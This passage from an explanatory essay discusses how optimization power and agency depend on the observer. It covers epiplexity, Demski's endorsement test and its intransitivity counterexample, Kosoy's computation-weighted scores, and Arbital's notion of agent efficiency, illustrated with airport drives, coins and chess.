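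If the passenger on the airport drive has a map in a cipher they can't break, they still can't tell which routes reach the airport in time, so they still measure 11 bits. An observer with unlimited ability could work this out from the same map and would measure no gap.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single cases, which can be negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring its input. Similarly, the gap was −6.6 bits for the airport drives that arrive late.

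### Separating structure from noise

The word "epiplexity" is short for epistemic complexity. Finzi and colleagues use it for the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can find in data. To calculate it:

1. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a given time limit.
2. For each program, add its length in bits to the average surprise that its probabilities leave.
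3. Choose the program with the lowest total.

The length of this program is the epiplexity, and the remaining surprise is the *time-bounded entropy*. The best fast program for the generator's output treats every bit as a fair coin flip. That program is very short, so the output has almost no epiplexity and about a million bits of time-bounded entropy.

In the Game of Life, by contrast, the rule for cells is short, but an observer without the computing power to run it has to learn how gliders and other objects move, which may take a longer program than the rule. Epiplexity is therefore a way to measure the kind of pattern that Dennett thought a physical prediction would miss. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) adopts the idea for machine learning in physics, where finite precision, memory and training time limit what a system can extract from data.

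A time limit alone doesn't make a *known* outcome uncertain, however. A fast program can print the million-bit string that the generator produced today, because the program can contain the generator and the 256-bit seed. The total for that string is therefore only 256 bits plus the length of the generator. We get a million bits only by averaging over all the seeds that might have been used. So even with a limited observer, somebody has to choose which cases to average over.

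Epiplexity doesn't include a preference ordering either. It may measure how much a limited observer would have to learn to predict a chess program, but not how well the program plays.

### Would Alice make the same choice?

Demski proposes a test that does involve a goal. Alice sees Bob as optimizing for a goal if, on learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. Demski calls this *endorsement*. In words:

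Alice's choice for Bob's goal, after learning that Bob chose *a* = *a*

A simpler version applies to beliefs. Alice and Bob both think a tossed coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and then Bob looks at it. Alice hasn't looked, but she knows that Bob's belief now depends on how the coin landed. If she learns that he is 99 percent sure of heads, she becomes 99 percent sure too. She only has to think that Bob knows more than she does, not that he is infallible.

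Alice can endorse a choice without endorsing the belief behind it. Suppose she knows that Bob misreads one coin in ten but always claims to be 99 percent sure. If he reports heads, she will be only 90 percent sure of it, but if she has to bet on the coin, she will still bet on heads, as he would.

Endorsement lets Alice use her honest beliefs. To calculate the baseline for the airport drive, the passenger had to set aside the friend's competence, which led to Demski's worry about needing an agent detector. Here the passenger keeps believing that the friend is competent, and copies the friend for that reason. The passenger doesn't know which way to go at a junction, but on learning that the friend turned left, concludes that left is a good way to go. If the driver had rolled a die instead, learning the result would give the passenger no reason to prefer that turn.

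Alice still has to decide what to treat as Bob's choice and which goal to test. For example, she could treat a river's bends as choices. If she wanted to dig a canal to the sea and didn't know the terrain, she would do well to follow the bends, so she would endorse the river as optimizing for low ground.

Demski's first version assumed that Alice always finds the choice with the highest expected utility. He changed this because it implicitly gave her unlimited computing power, which would make it harder for her to recognize agents with less. In the revised version, Alice chooses by whatever method she can carry out.

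### What a perfect predictor would endorse

Laplace's demon learns nothing from hearing which way the friend turned. It can still check whether the route reaches the airport in time, and if it does, the demon has no reason to choose differently. But it would approve of the same route if the friend had chosen it by rolling a die. Endorsement based on the demon's own beliefs therefore distinguishes good results from bad ones, but not skill from luck.

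To tell them apart, the demon would have to consider what it would think if the friend had gone another way, which it knows didn't happen. Demski prefers to allow conditional probabilities for events of probability 0, since we can reasonably ask how likely a meteor is to hit land if it strikes exactly on the equator. But allowing them doesn't determine whether the demon should imagine the friend making a mistake in the actual city or choosing correctly in a different one.

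Demski suggests that Alice should judge from her prior, meaning what she believed before getting her evidence. For the demon, this could mean going back to a state in which it hadn't yet seen a map but knew that the friend knew the city. It would then endorse the friend for the same reason the passenger does. If the prior also left out the friend's competence, the demon would have no reason to endorse the friend, so we have to choose which facts the prior contains.

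Going back to a prior doesn't help with chess. The best move follows from the rules and the board, so Alice could find it before receiving any other evidence if she had unlimited computing power. We have to limit her computing power separately, and Demski suggests considering observers from different complexity classes. A complexity class is a set of problems that can be solved within a given kind of limit on time or memory.

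### Can Alice rank the experts she trusts?

Endorsement is either yes or no. To get degrees of trust, Demski compares two people. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still follow Carol after learning Bob's choice, but wouldn't still follow Bob after learning Carol's. Demski expected this relation to be transitive, so that if Carol ranks above Bob and Bob above Dan, Carol would rank above Dan.

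A commenter found a counterexample. Alice wants to guess how a fair coin landed. Bob looks at the coin and says how it landed, but he is wrong a quarter of the time. Carol does the same but is wrong only one time in 100. Dan says "heads" if Carol was wrong and "tails" if she was right.

Alice learns nothing about the coin from Dan's call unless she also knows Carol's, so when she hears only Bob and Dan, she always follows Bob. When she hears only Carol and Bob, she always follows Carol, who is right in 97 percent of their disagreements. But when she hears only Carol and Dan, and Dan says "heads", she knows that Carol is wrong and does the opposite of what Carol says. So Carol ranks above Bob and Bob above Dan, but Carol doesn't rank above Dan.

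Dan isn't really guessing the coin, but transitivity still fails if we rank only people whom Alice would follow if she heard from nobody else. Suppose Dan says "heads" whenever Carol wrongly says "tails", and also once in 200 of the times when she rightly says "tails". Otherwise he says "tails". Dan's calls are now slightly better than chance, so Alice would follow them if she heard only from him. The three comparisons still have the same results as before, because when Carol says "tails" and Dan says "heads", heads is twice as likely as tails.

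The commenter suggested that it might help if the experts' choices carried no information about one another, but thought requiring independence was probably too strong. Real experts who have read the same books or looked at the same coin won't be independent. Without some such condition, Alice can use endorsement to decide whom to follow in a particular comparison, but not to place every optimizer on a single scale.

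### Children and smaller perspectives

Altair objected that children are strongly agentic even though he does everything more competently than they do. Another reader asked whether Alice could ever recognize agents weaker than herself. If she plays chess better than Bob, she won't copy his moves, although a weaker player might.

Demski replied that children count as agents in many cases because they surprise him often enough while pursuing their own goals. He also suggested looking at them from "smaller" perspectives, with less time, memory or data. Suppose a child is searching for a toy that a parent has hidden. The parent knows where it is, so they wouldn't copy the child's search. A parent who didn't know, but who knew that the child had seen someone hide it, would look wherever the child looked, even though the child is doing the same thing in both cases.

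This answers the objection, but we need some limit on how small a perspective can be. Someone who knows only that most clocks work would set their watch by a stopped clock. If an optimizer is anything that *some* ignorant observer would copy, then a stopped clock is an optimizer. The smaller perspective has to leave out what the observer knows about the answer but keep what they know about the system's reliability. That is easy with the child and the toy, but it again requires us to separate the optimizer from its circumstances.

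Altair also thinks that endorsement describes agents better than optimization in general. He can predict that erosion will wear down a mountain while knowing very little about the chemistry, and this doesn't require anything to have beliefs. Demski accepts that his notion is more subjective than Flint's. He is interested in when we trust an optimizer, which depends on us as well as on how well it optimizes.

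### Putting a price on computation

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of agency, noted a similar effect in her own approach. A system can look like an agent to an observer with limited computing power but not to one with much more. Kosoy distinguishes limited computing power from limited information. An agent far more capable than the observer may still have false beliefs about things only the observer has seen, and an arbitrarily intelligent AI that received no outside information would struggle to infer some of what people know.

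One of Kosoy's definitions gives every program a score that combines its length with the time and memory it uses. The definition then measures how much higher the score is for achieving a result than for describing the goal and the world. Because the score uses the logarithm of the running time, trying every possible answer of a given length scores about the same as storing the right one.

Suppose describing a game and how to win it takes 1,000 bits, and checking who has won takes 2¹⁰ steps. A short program of 1,100 bits plays perfectly by searching every line of play, which takes 2¹⁵⁰ steps. A longer program of 5,000 bits plays just as well in 2³⁰ steps because it stores knowledge about the game. If no other program that plays as well is cheaper, the scores are:

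| Price per doubling of running time | Cost of goal and game | Cost of short program | Cost of long program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 10 bits | 1,100 | 2,600 | 5,300 | 1,500 |
| 100 bits | 2,000 | 16,100 | 8,000 | 6,000 |

The score is the complexity of the simpler program minus the complexity of the goal and the game. If complexity doesn't include computation, a program that plays perfectly is only slightly more complex than a description of the game, so perfect play gets a low score. As computation is given more weight, the score rises, although the moves stay the same.

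Kosoy observed that, for a fixed goal and world, this is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power. The outcomes here are programs, and the baseline gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its penalty. The demon can use this baseline as well as anyone, because the definition sets the penalty for computation, however easy computation is for the demon.

According to a comment under *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, a later measure called ADAM might give low scores to some programs that are clearly agents, because explicit optimization algorithms are simple. The first row of the table shows how this can happen. The score also depends on the choice of computer, as Kolmogorov complexity does, so a score of 100 bits may mean very little.

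### Obvious solutions and undetectable errors

People already judge optimization relative to their own abilities. When Yudkowsky explained why easy solutions don't impress us, he was partly replying to people who said in 2008 that AI had made no progress. They took a basic level of intelligence for granted, a much higher standard than a random process, and noticed only that machines fell short of it.

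A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly argued that playing checkers requires no optimization power because a program had solved the game. Another reader replied that it would be very odd to call something an optimization problem only until we have the solution. Yudkowsky thought chess might likewise look pointless to a mind far beyond ours.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* turns dependence on the observer into a definition. An agent is efficient relative to you if it never makes an error that you can systematically predict. This applies to both beliefs and actions:

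- **Beliefs.** You can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't expect its estimate to be 10 percent too high, since it could make the same correction as you.
- **Actions.** By its own preferences, it always does at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* applies this to a chess engine from 2015. As with Deep Blue, if a move looks bad to you, that is a sign that you have misjudged it. This is close to endorsement, because you would adopt the engine's move once you learned what it was.

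An agent can be efficient even relative to a perfect predictor. A program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly is efficient relative to everyone, including the demon, because no strategy does better against an opponent who also plays perfectly. The program can also be predictable, so efficiency differs from Vingean agency. But more capable observers can spot mistakes by more agents, and only agents that do as well as possible remain efficient relative to the demon.

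This makes efficiency too demanding as a test for optimization. When a company dismisses its chief executive, its share price may jump because investors had long known that keeping the executive was a mistake. The company wasn't efficient relative to those investors, but it may still have been very good at making money. A commenter similarly argued that being better than people in every way is enough to produce many of the effects that interest us, but almost none of them require it.

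### Is the choice of observer only a convention?

A fact can depend on an observer without being a matter of opinion. Whether a suitcase is too heavy for someone to lift depends on the person as well as the suitcase, but the person can be wrong about it. Likewise, if a player can't find a better move than a chess engine's, that is a fact about the player and the engine. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses both human-relative thresholds, such as efficiency, and absolute ones, such as whether a system chooses actions for their expected consequences. The demon could check whether a system meets either kind of threshold.

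It is harder to choose an observer when nobody has specified one. A fairly natural choice from computer science is an observer that can use any method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This class of methods is almost the same for every ordinary kind of computer. But Finzi and colleagues point out that tighter limits, such as quadratic time, may matter just as much in machine learning. For a single 256-bit seed, there is also no sharp line between methods that are fast enough and methods that aren't.

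We could instead use the abilities people have at the time of measurement. Scores would then fall as people learned more and computers became cheaper. A chess program could lose optimization power over the years while playing the same moves, which is a slower version of the problem the demon raised.

We could also report a score for each observer instead of choosing one. On the airport drive, everyone, including the demon, can agree that the gap is 11 bits for a passenger without a map and 0 for one with a map of the good routes. To get a single figure, we have to choose an observer, but the choice needn't be arbitrary, because we can use the one who has a decision to make. A traveler deciding whether to ask a friend for a lift should use 11 bits if they don't know the way and 0 if they have the map.
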